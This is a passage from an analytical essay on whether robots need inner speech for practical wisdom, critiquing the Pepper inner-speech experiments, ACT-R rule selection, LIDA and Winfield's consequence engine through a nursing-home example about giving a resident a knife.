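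Inner speech can also be a monologue or a dialogue. A monologue expresses one point of view and needs no answer, while a dialogue includes at least two points of view (Geraci, D'Amico and colleagues, 2021, *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*). *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020) describes the dialogue form as asking oneself questions and answering them. For example, "She always liked a proper table" is monologue, while "Does she want to cut something, or does her place look wrong to her?" begins a dialogue. The robots speak aloud in full sentences, often in questions and answers, so in Vygotsky's terms their talk is closer to a five-year-old's private speech than to an adult's inner speech.

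The robot builders are most interested in two further kinds of inner speech, evaluative and moral. In *What robots want?*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) describe evaluative inner speech as analysing the risks and benefits of a decision, or whether an action is feasible. Moral inner speech arises when someone has to judge whether a decision is morally right. Citing a 2019 experiment, they add that people who talk to themselves in this way during a task often perform better.

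### What inner speech helps with

In that experiment, reported in *Talking matters* (Gade and Paelecke, 2019), 163 people answered questionnaires about their habits of inner speech and then did six laboratory tasks. In the Simon task, they pressed one key for a square and another for a diamond. The shape appeared on the left or right of the screen. Its position was irrelevant, but people were slightly slower when it appeared on the opposite side from the correct key. In the arrow task, they reported which way a central arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows around it. The delay caused by the misleading information measures how well people resolve the conflict.

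The average delay was 6 milliseconds in the Simon task and 98 in the arrow task. The delays were 6 and 10 milliseconds shorter, respectively, for people who scored one standard deviation above the mean for evaluative and motivational inner speech, which is higher than roughly five people in six. The analysis adjusted for intelligence and working memory. This kind of inner speech did not predict performance in the other four tasks, which included naming the ink colour of a printed colour word and switching between two rules.

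This is weak support for the robot builders' claim. Gade and Paelecke measured what people said they habitually do, so the study cannot show that talking to themselves made anyone faster. Their planned statistical model did not fit the data, so they analysed the data piecemeal, with many comparisons, and some of the results could have arisen by chance. On a second questionnaire, people who often criticised themselves had a smaller Simon delay, but those who scored high on "self-reinforcement" had a larger one. Geraci and colleagues nevertheless write that inner speech "improved" performance in the Simon task. Gade and Paelecke also did not include a moral task, and the evaluative inner speech they measured consisted of things like telling oneself not to do something, which is very different from weighing up whether to give Mrs Keane a knife.

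Better evidence comes from experiments that interfere with inner speech. In articulatory suppression, participants repeat a word or syllable aloud while doing another task, which makes it hard to talk to themselves. Others tap a foot or a pattern instead, so that researchers can allow for the effect of doing two things at once. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe a study in which people had to respond to some signals but not to others. Those repeating words responded wrongly more often than those tapping. In other studies, suppression slowed people down when they had to alternate between two kinds of sum, but less so when the screen showed which kind came next. Inner speech seems to have worked as a reminder, as it might in the nursing home if the carer muttered "not the steak knife" while reaching into the drawer.

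Such experiments are easy to over-interpret. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* (2013) gives the example of reasoning about other people's mistaken beliefs, which a carer has to do when a resident thinks it is still breakfast time. Suppressing speech had seemed to disrupt this ability in particular, but when later researchers matched the verbal and non-verbal distractions more closely for difficulty, both disrupted it similarly.

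A little evidence suggests that asking oneself questions helps. People who silently asked themselves "Will I?" before solving anagrams did better than people who told themselves "I will", although nobody could check that they had followed the instruction. But putting something into words can also make it harder to recognise. In an experiment that 31 laboratories repeated, witnesses who described a criminal's face in words were then worse at recognising it, by between 4 and 16 per cent depending on when they gave the description. If practical wisdom depends on perceiving the particular case, this is a reason for caution, because a carer who has told herself that Mrs Keane is "agitated" may stop looking at Mrs Keane's hands.

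### People with little inner speech

If wise judgement needed inner speech, people with little of it should judge badly. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but there is evidence about simpler abilities. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. They quote an earlier paper by Chella and Pipitone as an example of the common assumption that everyone has an inner dialogue.

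From lists of five unrelated words, the group with less inner speech recalled an average of 3.69 in the right position, against 4.19 for the other group. They were also less accurate at judging from pictures whether the names of two objects rhymed. Both gaps disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during the task, so speech apparently helped whether silent or aloud. The groups did not differ reliably in switching between addition and subtraction, even when they had to remember for themselves which came next. They also did not differ in how the categories "cat" and "dog" affected their ability to tell similar silhouettes apart.

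Nedergaard suggests that people without an inner voice may have learned other strategies. According to the University of Copenhagen (2024), some participants said they tapped with the index finger for one type of task and the middle finger for the other. A suppression experiment could easily miss such strategies, because it blocks inner speech in people who are used to having it and gives them no time to find a substitute.

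The study was large enough to detect only medium or large differences, so it does not rule out a small effect of inner speech on switching. Its participants also had little inner speech rather than none. A published commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (2025), found no compelling evidence that anyone lacks it altogether.

Other findings support this. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough conclude that inner speech does not appear necessary for logical reasoning, even about verbal material, because verbal interference generally disrupts such reasoning no more than spatial interference does. When researchers train people to report their experience carefully and then ask them at random moments what is going through their minds, they report inner speech only about a quarter of the time. Some people report what the psychologist Russell Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking, a definite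 thought without words or images.

None of this shows that practical wisdom is possible without language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015) reports that people who had lost language through brain damage also tended to reason worse on non-verbal tests. Those who could still repeat words fairly well but had trouble understanding them did very badly, which suggests that understanding language matters more than rehearsing it. The carer may have needed language to learn what shame and dignity are, but she may not need to say the words to herself at lunch.

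### Seeing what to do without deliberating

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought explicit deliberation was mainly for beginners. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor told her to, while an experienced driver changes when it feels right and often cannot say which cues she used. In *What Is Morality?* (1990), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart extended this account of skill to ethics. They argued that most ethical life consists of unreflective responses, and that an ethical expert in a familiar situation usually sees what to do and does it.

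The brothers had tried something like a suppression experiment on a chess player. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Laboratory research is partly consistent with this result. *How Abstract (Non-embodied) Linguistic Representations Augment Cognitive Control* (2020) describes a study in which suppressing speech hurt people's performance while they were first learning a task but not later. Language may help people set up a new task and then become unnecessary.

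On this view, a carer with thirty years of good practice sees the fish and Mrs Keane's face, and lays butter knives without a sentence passing through her mind. A trainee has to work it out: "She cut herself yesterday. What with? The steak knife. But if she's the only one without a knife, everyone will notice." Both lay the table the same way. Crediting only the trainee with practical wisdom would reward her for her inexperience.

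Chess is a favourable example for the theory, though, because a player soon finds out whether a move was bad. A carer may humiliate residents for years without anybody telling her, and her responses will become fast and confident whether or not they are good. Dreyfus also accepted that experts deliberate when a situation is unfamiliar or a great deal is at stake, often by questioning their first impression rather than by calculating from rules. Sullins designed artificial phronesis for novel situations, and much of his project is therefore unaffected by Dreyfus's account of familiar ones.

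Bernard Williams raises a different worry about deliberation in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), where he discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might want the man to think that she is his wife and that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams replies that this gives the man "one thought too many", and that his wife might have hoped the thought of her would be enough to move him.

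Williams objected to what the man thinks, not to how much he thinks. The man can wonder whether to swim or throw a rope without insulting anyone. Similarly, the carer can ask herself what is for lunch and whether Mrs Keane's hands are steady. But if she has to check that the home's dignity policy allows her to care about Mrs Keane's embarrassment, something is wrong with her, even if she then does everything right. A robot that explains its decisions by citing a rule at every step risks reasoning this way all the time. A robot that followed the same rule silently would be no better, because the fault is in its reason for acting.

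Doing the right thing without thinking cannot be enough for virtue, however, since the helper who refused Mrs Keane her knife in front of the whole table probably didn't stop to think either. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Julia Annas agrees that virtue resembles a practical skill and that virtuous people often respond at once, but she distinguishes skill from routine. Someone who drives home the same way every day can do it while thinking about something else. A skilled pianist also plays without thinking about each note, but she can still improve and she adapts her playing to the piece. She learned from teachers who could explain why they played as they did, and she wanted to understand their reasons instead of just copying what they did. Annas holds that a virtuous person can likewise give reasons for what she does, though she need not rehearse them beforehand.

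Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* makes a similar demand of robots. It says that a full ethical agent must be able to make moral judgements and account for its choices, and that no machine yet qualified when the article was written. Current language models can produce an account of almost any choice, so the ability to offer one no longer separates people from machines, and the test should be whether the account is true.

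Annas's requirement need not exclude good people who are not good with words, because a reason does not have to be a principle. For the carer who could only say, "You just don't see it," it would be enough to add, "They've all got the same one," or to nod towards the other places at the table. If she could do nothing of the kind, and kept laying butter knives even when lunch was lamb chops, we could fairly suspect that she was only following a routine.

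### Producing, checking and explaining

The carer might use inner speech in any of three ways. She might form her judgement through it, so that without it she would have no view about the knife. She might use it to check a judgement she reached in another way. Or she might use it after she has acted, to explain her judgement to herself or to the evening shift.

Making her count aloud while she lays the table would take the talk away and help to tell these apart. If she no longer has any idea what to do about Mrs Keane, the talk was producing her judgement. If she manages well on most days but puts out butter knives with the chops, the talk was checking it. If she lays the table as well as ever but has nothing to tell the evening shift, the talk was only explaining it.

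The evidence from people most strongly supports a role for inner speech in checking judgements, since interfering with inner speech makes it harder to hold back a wrong response or remember which rule applies. However, this evidence comes from simple tasks with no moral content. The case that inner speech is needed to produce judgements is reasonable for beginners but weak for experts, and people who report little inner speech seem to find other ways of keeping track. Explaining a judgement hardly requires inner speech. Annas requires an ability to give reasons, and the carer could first use it when a colleague asks. She might also sincerely give a false explanation, saying that she was thinking of Mrs Keane's dignity when in fact she took the butter knives because that drawer was open.

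Robot builders can design a robot that does nothing until it has said something to itself. Sullins wants only a functional equivalent of practical wisdom, so it would not matter that expert carers work differently. But if the robot need not work as people do, psychology offers little support for the design, because the fact that people talk to themselves is no evidence that a robot will judge better if it does.

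Some proposals do need inner speech to produce the judgement. In *Inner Speech for Ethics by Design*, Pipitone, Chella and De Caro (2026) make inner speech the internal workspace in which an agent interprets what matters morally and weighs alternative actions. They also want it to monitor the agent and make the agent's motives intelligible, so their architecture relies on all three claims. Pipitone and Chella likewise expect a robot to resolve conflicts better by talking, and describe its speech as an "explainable" log that people can follow without technical knowledge. Sullins (2023), in a talk on robots in elder care, said both that inner dialogue helps users understand the machine and that it plays a role in phronesis. Evidence that it helps users would not show that it contributes to phronesis, because a robot could clearly explain a foolish decision.

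Other proposals require less. Chella, Pipitone and Sullins (2024), in *Competent moral reasoning in robot applications*, hypothesise that teams of people and machines will produce more ethical outcomes if the machine shares its reasoning. The robot must then explain itself truthfully and early enough for a person to check its reasoning. If it says "the chart puts a steak knife here" while its arm is still moving, the carer can stop it. Pipitone, Seidita and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking practical wisdom through the inner voice of robots*, ask whether hearing a robot's inner dialogue can help the people who work with it develop phronesis. A robot without practical wisdom might manage that, provided what it said drew their attention to the right things.

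## How a robot talks itself through a conflict

The Palermo researchers ran their inner speech experiments on Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics, which laid a lunch table with a human partner. In the design Chella and colleagues published in 2020, the speech component follows the psychologist Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory, the store that keeps a little information in mind while a person uses it. In Baddeley's theory, someone trying to remember a phone number holds its sound for a second or two in a kind of inner ear and repeats it with an inner voice before it fades. The robot has a similar loop, but each sentence that passes through it can also retrieve new information from long-term memory.

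Suppose Pepper is looking at a table with fruit and cutlery on it. Its vision system produces the labels "apple", "round" and "green", which queue up in the inner ear, and the robot processes "apple" first. Its long-term memory for facts (declarative memory) records that an apple is a fruit, so the robot produces the sentence "apple is a fruit", which goes back into the inner ear as if somebody in the room had said it. On the second pass, the robot finds that oranges are fruit too, says so, and looks for an orange on the table. It may then move on to "knife", because a small neural network has learned from earlier scenes that fruit and cutlery tend to appear together.

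The robot can feed the sentence back to itself silently, inside the program, or say it aloud and pick up its own voice. The next step is the same either way, but a person can follow along only if the robot speaks aloud.

A programmer could make the robot look for oranges without using any sentences, by having one part of the program call another. *Introducing Brain-like Concepts to Embodied Hand-crafted Dialog Management System* (2024) acknowledges this about a similar system, which asks itself "What time is it?" when it needs to know the time. Its inner speech is "not fundamentally different from calling an internal function". The advantages are that anyone inspecting the system can read what it is doing, and that the same mechanism answers questions from both the system and its users.

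### How ACT-R chooses what to do next

For the version they put on the robot in 2021, Pipitone and Chella used ACT-R, a psychological theory of human thinking that is also a piece of software. ACT-R has two kinds of knowledge, which *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) illustrates with simple examples. Declarative knowledge consists of facts, such as that an apple is a kind of fruit. Procedural knowledge consists of production rules, which have an "if" part and a "then" part: if you have finished preparing your answer, then click the submit button. The program keeps whatever it is currently dealing with in a few small stores called buffers. When the contents of the buffers match a rule's "if" part, the rule can fire, which means that the program carries out the "then" part. One of Pepper's rules goes roughly like this:

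If the robot has just heard itself say that a position breaks the etiquette, it assesses the risk and finds the next sentence to say.

Often several rules match at once, but only one can fire at a time. In the version of the theory that Anderson and colleagues (2004) set out in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, the program gives every matching rule a utility and fires the rule with the highest:

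> *U* = *PG* − *C*

*P* is the estimated probability that the program will reach its current goal if it uses this rule, *G* is the value of the goal, and *C* is the expected cost, usually in time. For example, suppose that a laid table is worth 20 and that two rules match a strange request. Asking the partner leads to a laid table nine times in ten and has a *C* of 8, so its utility is 18 − 8 = 10. Going ahead without asking works six times in ten and has a *C* of 3, so its utility is 12 − 3 = 9.

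The program adds random noise to the utilities, so the chance of choosing a rule is proportional to *e*^(*U*/*t*), where *t* sets the amount of noise and is usually about 0.5. With these numbers, the program would ask about 88 per cent of the time. It also learns, because *P* is roughly the share of a rule's past uses that succeeded. Later versions work similarly. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), the choice depends on how well a rule matches the buffers and on its utility, which the program updates whenever it receives a reward.

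This is a fairly exact model of what Aristotle called cleverness. The value of the goal is the same for all the competing rules, so the formula ranks ways of reaching the goal without assessing whether the goal is good. If the goal is a quiet shift, telling Mrs Keane that her knife is in the wash scores very well, because it works every day and takes five seconds.

When several facts would answer the same query, ACT-R also has to choose between them, and it does so by activation, a number that rises when the program uses a fact and falls over time. Pepper's next sentence usually depends on this second mechanism, because the designers stored the dialogue as facts, each linking one sentence to a possible reply. If somebody asks the robot to pick up the table, it tells itself that this is impossible and that the request makes no sense. It can then continue with "Sorry human, the table is too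 heavy for me" or "It's a stupid action...". The two are equally likely at the start of a session. Whichever one the robot uses becomes more likely next time, which keeps it from contradicting itself.

So the robot tends to repeat a remark because it has made it before, whether or not the remark helped. A carer who worked this way would keep refusing requests for knives in front of the whole table because she had refused one that way at supper.

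People usually need to say less to themselves as they get better at a task, and a mechanism in ACT-R could have a similar effect. When two rules repeatedly fire one after the other, the program can merge them into one and skip the step in between. But Anderson and colleagues explain that it cannot merge two rules if the second has to wait for the robot to perceive something or finish a movement. In the Palermo design, every sentence goes out through a speech module and comes back through a hearing module. So even with this kind of learning switched on, Pepper could not drop the sentences as an experienced carer does, however often it repeated the task.

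### A napkin on a fork

Pipitone and Chella's most detailed example begins when the partner says, "Place the napkin on the fork." Speech-recognition software turns this into text, and another program removes words like "the". Four rules pick up the remaining words, "place", "napkin", "on" and "fork", and the robot looks up what they mean. It now has an action, an object and a location, and it says, "I have to place the napkin on the fork."

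When the robot hears this, another rule fires and it asks itself, "What does the etiquette require?" The designers have stored an etiquette chart in its memory as facts about where things go, such as the fork to the left of the plate. The robot looks for a fact that puts the napkin on the fork and finds none. After a few more sentences it announces, "The position contravenes the etiquette! It has to stay on the plate!"

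This sentence also returns as input and triggers the rule about breaches of etiquette. The robot assesses the risk and retrieves its next sentence, "Sorry, do you desire that?" The question is outer speech because it is for the partner. The robot then stops listening to itself and waits for a yes or no, the only answers it can recognise at this point.

The partner says, "Yes, I do." The designers gave actions a risk value and a benefit value, and a typical entry for breaking the etiquette has a risk of 0.8 and a benefit of 0.2. The word "yes" triggers a rule that raises the benefit of putting the napkin on the fork. The robot says, "Ok, I prefer to follow your desire", and starts to move. It has spent 56 seconds on the conflict, and 67 seconds have passed since the request.

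The robot finds the conflict and the partner resolves it. The robot doesn't consider why anyone might want a napkin on a fork, or whether the etiquette matters at this lunch. Its only weighing is to raise one number, which it does because the partner said yes. Asking the partner is a sensible way to decide where a napkin goes, because if she is the one having lunch, the choice is hers.

Each sentence in the robot's inner speech triggers the next step, and in that sense the speech produces its decision. The meaning of the sentences matters less, because the rules match the announcement about etiquette as a string of characters. If the designers replaced it everywhere in the program with the word "blue", the robot would still ask its question and move the napkin, though its partner would be confused. Something similar is true of any computer program, so this doesn't prove that the robot isn't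 deliberating, but it suggests that the English is mainly for the person listening.

### Sixty trials

Pipitone and Chella tested the robot in their laboratory with one participant, who made 60 requests. The robot talked to itself in the first block of 30 trials but not in the second. In 20 trials of each block there was a conflict: the request broke the etiquette, the participant asked for something that was already on the table, or part of the robot was out of order, such as an overheated right arm.

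The researchers wrote the requests in advance and simulated the faults by typing them in. They also entered the starting position of every object in Pepper's memory, so the robot did not use its cameras to see the table. They glued plastic cutlery to sponges so that Pepper could grip it.

| | With inner speech | Without inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 30 |
| Successful | 26 | 18 |
| Judged transparent by the partner | 28 | 12 |
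| Average time spent on a conflict | 47 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Average time from request to action | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |

Pipitone and Chella conclude that inner speech makes the robot more reliable and easier to understand, though they accept that its slowness could be a weakness. They say the extra time is not wasted, because the partner spends it listening to the robot or answering its questions. That may be true in a laboratory, but in a nursing home with twelve places to lay and three or four objects at each, a minute per object would take 36 to 48 minutes before every meal.

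The main problem with the comparison is that the silent robot lost both its inner speech and the chance to ask the partner what to do. In the second block, when the partner asked for the napkin on the fork, the silent robot still detected the mismatch with the chart, so it didn't need inner speech to notice the conflict. It then either did nothing or put the napkin on the fork anyway, and Pipitone and Chella counted the trial as a failure. The talking robot did better on this trial because it asked a question and got an answer.

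Robots can ask clarifying questions without talking to themselves. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes a robot that deals with an ambiguous command by simulating each possible meaning. It discards any meaning that would require something forbidden or impossible. If one meaning is left, the robot states it and acts on it. If several are left, it asks which one the speaker wants, and if none is left, it explains why it can't comply.

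A fairer test would have added a third block, in which Pepper said nothing to itself but could still ask, "The napkin goes on the plate. Do you want it on the fork?" On the napkin trial, at least, this robot should do as well as the one that talks to itself, and be much faster. A fourth block could have let the robot talk to itself but not ask the partner anything, which would show what the talking achieves alone. Without these blocks, we can't tell whether inner speech is the part that helps. Pipitone and Chella could reply that in their design the question grows out of the inner dialogue, so it makes sense to test the two together. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the whole package improves on an ordinary Pepper, which it probably does.

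The scoring raises a second problem. By the stated criterion, a trial succeeds if the robot carries out the request "without infringing the rules". Yet when the talking robot broke the etiquette by putting the napkin on the fork, the trial counted as a success. When the silent robot did the same, the trial counted as a failure, though the table looked the same.

A good defence of this is that etiquette is for the benefit of the people eating, so a diner who says she wants her napkin on the fork has arguably waived the rule. But then the experiment was measuring whether the robot got permission, a different criterion, which a robot with no way of asking could not meet. In another trial, the partner told the robot to pick up a fork that was already on the table. The talking robot questioned aloud whether its knowledge was wrong and asked, "What do you really want?" The partner asked for a glass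 instead, which also counted as a success, although it was not the trial's intended outcome.

The totals also don't quite fit the explanation. Pipitone and Chella write that without inner dialogue, the robot's default behaviour does not let it finish the task when there is a conflict. But only ten trials in the silent block had no conflict, and 18 succeeded, so the silent robot must have completed at least eight trials with a conflict. Knowing which ones would help show what inner speech added in the others.

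The transparency scores come from the same participant, who reported after each trial whether they believed the robot's behaviour could be reproduced. This was easier to believe when the robot explained itself, a result Pipitone and Chella call obvious. In a more interesting case, the silent robot couldn't pick up the fork that was already on the table. It stopped and said why, but the partner still judged the trial not transparent. Explaining the failure was apparently not enough, perhaps because the partner wanted to hear how the robot had reached it. It is hard to conclude more from a single participant, who knew which version was running as soon as the robot spoke. More participants would not have separated the effect of talking from the effect of asking, but they would have shown whether other people found the robot as clear.

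Pepper learned no new concepts in the experiment, which Pipitone and Chella list among the limitations of their study. The designers fixed the robot's knowledge in advance. On the software's web page, Pipitone explains that the facts and rules are in a folder of files, and that users can extend the robot's knowledge by adding facts. The robot did better in the first block because it was running more of the program, and there is no sign that it would have improved further on a second day. *Channeling the Inner Voice of Robots*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, overstated the result when it reported that "Pepper learned how to perform tasks better" through self-dialogue.

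The experiment showed that an inner-speech loop could run on a real robot, prompt it to ask a question at the right moment, and let a person hear where a conflict came from. But it is very weak evidence that talking to itself improves a robot's judgment.

### Asking this robot for a knife

If Mrs Keane says "Give me the knife" while Pepper is laying her table, the robot picks out "give" and "knife". She has not named a location, so Pepper has nothing to compare with the etiquette chart. The request has the same form as "Give me the napkin", which Pipitone and Chella use as their example of a trial without conflict. Pepper would presumably say that it has to pick up the knife, ask itself where the knife is, reply, "I did not pick it before. I can pick it now!", and then hand over the steak knife.

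This would be a successful trial by the experiment's standards, and probably a transparent one. The robot would have no moral inner speech, because nothing in its memory makes the request a moral matter. Its vocabulary for the lunch table covers six objects, seven actions and eight positions. It includes "knife" but not "thumb", "yesterday", "dementia" or "embarrassment". *A Social Robot with Inner Speech for Dietary Guidance* (2025) avoids this limit by having language models write the speech, but someone has to enter every consideration into the 2021 robot by hand.

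A designer who had heard about the accident could add an entry for giving Mrs Keane a knife, perhaps with a risk of 0.8, a benefit of 0.2 and the sentence "She cut her thumb yesterday!" At lunch Pepper would say this to itself, aloud, in front of her neighbours. Then it would ask her, "Sorry, do you desire that?" She would say yes, since she has just asked for a knife. The rule for "yes" would raise the benefit, and Pepper would tell her that it prefers to follow her desire, and give her the steak knife. She would be humiliated, as she was at supper, and would face the same danger as at yesterday's lunch.

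The question that resolves the napkin case does not help here, because Mrs Keane clearly wants the knife. The carer needs to know why she wants it and whether she can use it safely, and cannot learn either from a yes. If Mrs Keane answered, "It's not a proper table without one," she would be explaining why she wants it, but the robot would not recognise this as an answer.

Asking can also do harm by making an action seem more acceptable. Jackson and Williams report earlier experiments in which a person told a robot to punch a student and the robot asked which student. People who saw exchanges like this believed more strongly that the robot would consider the action permissible, and found it more permissible themselves. Those robots asked in order to clear up an ambiguity, while Pepper asks for confirmation, so Pepper's questions may not have the same effect. Still, if a robot asks a resident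 whether she really wants a steak knife, a new helper could easily conclude that steak knives are fine as long as the resident says yes.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that users should be able to override a robot's refusal if it protects only themselves, but not if it protects other people. The user should also have the authority to override the robot and accept liability for what follows. By the first test, Mrs Keane could insist on her knife, because she is the person it is most likely to cut. But someone who may not remember the accident is in a poor position to accept liability for another, and a bare "yes" does not show that she understands what she is agreeing to. If the robot has to ask someone, it would do better to quietly ask the carer.

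The 2020 design allows for silent inner speech, which would spare Mrs Keane the embarrassing announcement about her thumb. But it would also remove the main benefit of the experiment, because the carer could no longer hear what the robot was about to do. Pepper works slowly, so a carer who heard "I have to pick the knife" from across the room would have some time to step in. Since speaking aloud can reassure the carer and embarrass Mrs Keane at the same time, a robot would need some judgement about when to do it.

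Even a robot that asked the right person at the right volume would still be choosing between giving and refusing. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that disobey, includes a third response, which is to offer an alternative. In one of its scenarios, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that is too heavy for it, and the robot can refuse but offer to fetch a dolly instead. Offering the butter knife is the same kind of response. Pepper's designers could add "butter knife" to its vocabulary, along with a rule for offering one to anybody who has had an accident. But unless somebody also told Pepper what was for lunch, it would offer Mrs Keane a butter knife even when she was having lamb chops, which a butter knife doesn't cut well.

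## Deliberation without words: competing proposals, simulated consequences and learned virtue

Pepper would lay the table in the same way if its sentences were meaningless labels, which suggests that a robot might deliberate without words. Researchers have described several designs that do. In LIDA, a cognitive architecture, ideas compete for attention until one faces no objection. A group in Bristol built robots that simulate and compare the results of each possible action. Jakob Stenseke's software agents hardly deliberate before acting, because feedback has already shaped how they tend to act.

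### Proposers and objectors

The computer scientist Stan Franklin and his group in Memphis developed LIDA. It follows global workspace theory, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988 to explain what consciousness does. In Baars's theory, many specialised processes work in parallel in the brain, mostly unconsciously, and form coalitions that compete for attention. The person is conscious of the winning coalition's information, which goes out to all the other processes. They can use it to help choose an action.

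LIDA repeats this contest five to ten times a second. In each cycle the program updates its model of the situation, small processes push different parts of the model forward, one part wins, and the program picks an action. Most moral behaviour takes only one cycle, much as Dreyfus's experts respond without deliberating. Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, set out what should happen when a situation is too new for that. They borrow the idea from William James, and their example is an employee who thinks of copying her company's Photoshop software onto her computer at home:

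1. A proposer, a process that suggests an action, brings "copy the software" to mind, which starts a timer.
2. Memory links copying with stealing, so the rule against stealing comes up. An objector brings it to mind and stops the timer.
3. A supporter brings up the point that most of the work would be for the company, and the timer starts again.
4. If the timer runs out before anything else objects, the employee copies the software.

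To prevent endless argument, every idea loses some strength each time it comes to mind, and each new run of the timer is slightly shorter.

Wallach and colleagues call this an internal dialogue, but it doesn't have to use words. A proposal could return to the program as inner speech, as Pepper's sentences do, or a process could write it directly into the workspace. They say the choice makes "no functional difference" in LIDA.

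Suppose a robot running LIDA hears Mrs Keane ask for her knife. A proposer suggests giving it to her, and the memory of yesterday's accident produces an objection. Another proposer suggests refusing, and the memory of supper produces a second objection. Wallach and colleagues expect strong objections to outlast weak proposals and force more creative ones, so a proposer might then suggest the butter knife. If lunch is fish, no objection arises before the timer runs out, and the robot fetches the butter knife.

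This is better than Pepper's performance, because an objection to giving the knife does not automatically become a decision to refuse it. But in LIDA, a proposal goes ahead if no process objects to it, so if no process in the robot responds to embarrassment, the robot can refuse unopposed. Wallach and colleagues accept that somebody would have to design processes sensitive to morally relevant information, such as people's faces and voices. They also say that LIDA is "morally neutral" and lacks a theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and intend).

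Another weakness is fading, which helps the robot decide before the soup goes cold but means that an unanswered objection can lose because it has come up too often. Mrs Keane's accident is just as relevant the fifth time she asks for her knife. Fading may be realistic, since tired carers give in for the same reason, but it does not model their wisdom.

The Photoshop example describes what LIDA should do, not an actual run. In 2010 the group had implemented only parts of the architecture, although an earlier program, IDA, found new postings for US Navy sailors. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) used LIDA to argue that consciousness has a functional role in most, if not all, moral decisions. Chella considers a global workspace more versatile than a system that only checks actions against fixed rules, because different processes can examine a problem in terms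 of duties, benefits or past experience.

### A robot that tries things out first

At the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, Alan Winfield and his collaborators gave a robot a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) explain it with an example in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each of the robot's possible actions, then rates the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

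| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right, into the person | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A second program then applies an ethical rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes the action safest for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it should go right and bump into her, because a slow collision is less dangerous than a fall.

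The team tested this with small wheeled robots in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot, which could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, played the human. Twice a second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, projecting each one ten seconds ahead. The simulation ran on a laptop, and a tracking system supplied the robots' positions, so the trials tested the robot's choices but not its ability to sense its surroundings.

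When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When it shared the arena with one "human", it successfully left its route every time, drove close enough to make the other robot swerve away from the hole, and then continued to its destination. The team then added a second "human", as far from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one of them 16 times, both of them 3 times and neither of them 14 times.

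Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, says there was clearly time to rescue one. Videos of the failures showed the robot starting towards one "human", detecting the danger to the other, turning round, and reaching neither in time. He calls this dithering, but when a reader questioned his wording, he conceded that it was too anthropomorphic to write that the robot changes its mind. The engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of what the robot had been trying to do. This helped when there was one "human", because each fresh start corrected small errors in the last prediction, but when there were two, nothing made the robot continue a rescue it had begun. The successes were partly luck, because the "humans" never started at exactly the same place and time, and this sometimes broke the tie.

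Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for breaking ties because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. That would be a good reason if the robot had to choose between a child and an adult. But the two "humans" were alike, so there was no ethical reason to save one rather than the other, and under any ethical theory saving one is better than saving none. The robot needed to pick one and stick to it, not to compare its options better. Another reader of the blog quoted an Isaac Asimov novel in which robots do this, choosing at random when two courses of action seem equally bad.

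In the next version, the robot switched less readily. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used two humanoid robots, with one again playing the human. The program calculates how safe each of them would be from its predicted distance *d*, in metres, to a dangerous place:

> safety = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Somebody who ends up at the dangerous place scores 0.08, and somebody half a metre away scores 0.92. If an action would leave the human with a score of 0.75 or less, that score is the action's value. If the human would score above 0.75, the value depends on the robot's safety and whether it is following orders. The program imposes the best action only if it beats the next best by at least 0.2, which prevents pointless switching.

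In four experiments, the robot avoided danger when it had no orders, walked into danger when the "human" told it to, and stopped the "human" from reaching a dangerous place. It stopped the "human" even when it had orders to go elsewhere, and carried out those orders afterwards. Vanderelst and Winfield did not repeat the test with two endangered "humans". The 0.2 margin might have kept the robot on course once it had begun a rescue. But two equally good rescues would not differ by that much, so a robot that followed the rule literally might never begin one.

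### Simulating lunch

This robot's model of a person is very simple. She moves in a straight line towards her goal, stops when the robot comes close, is safer the further she is from danger, and likes the robot to follow her orders. If the steak knife counts as the danger, Mrs Keane is safest when it is out of reach. Her request counts as an order, but the robot puts safety first, so it refuses her in front of the whole table, and its program scores this outcome highly.

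A better model of Mrs Keane would help. Vanderelst and Winfield want robots to simulate people's emotions as well as their movements, though they think the model of the human may be the hardest part to build. A robot with such a model could compare a loud refusal with a quiet one. It might also predict that a kind plan won't work, because Mrs Keane, given lamb chops and a butter knife, will reach for her neighbour's steak knife.

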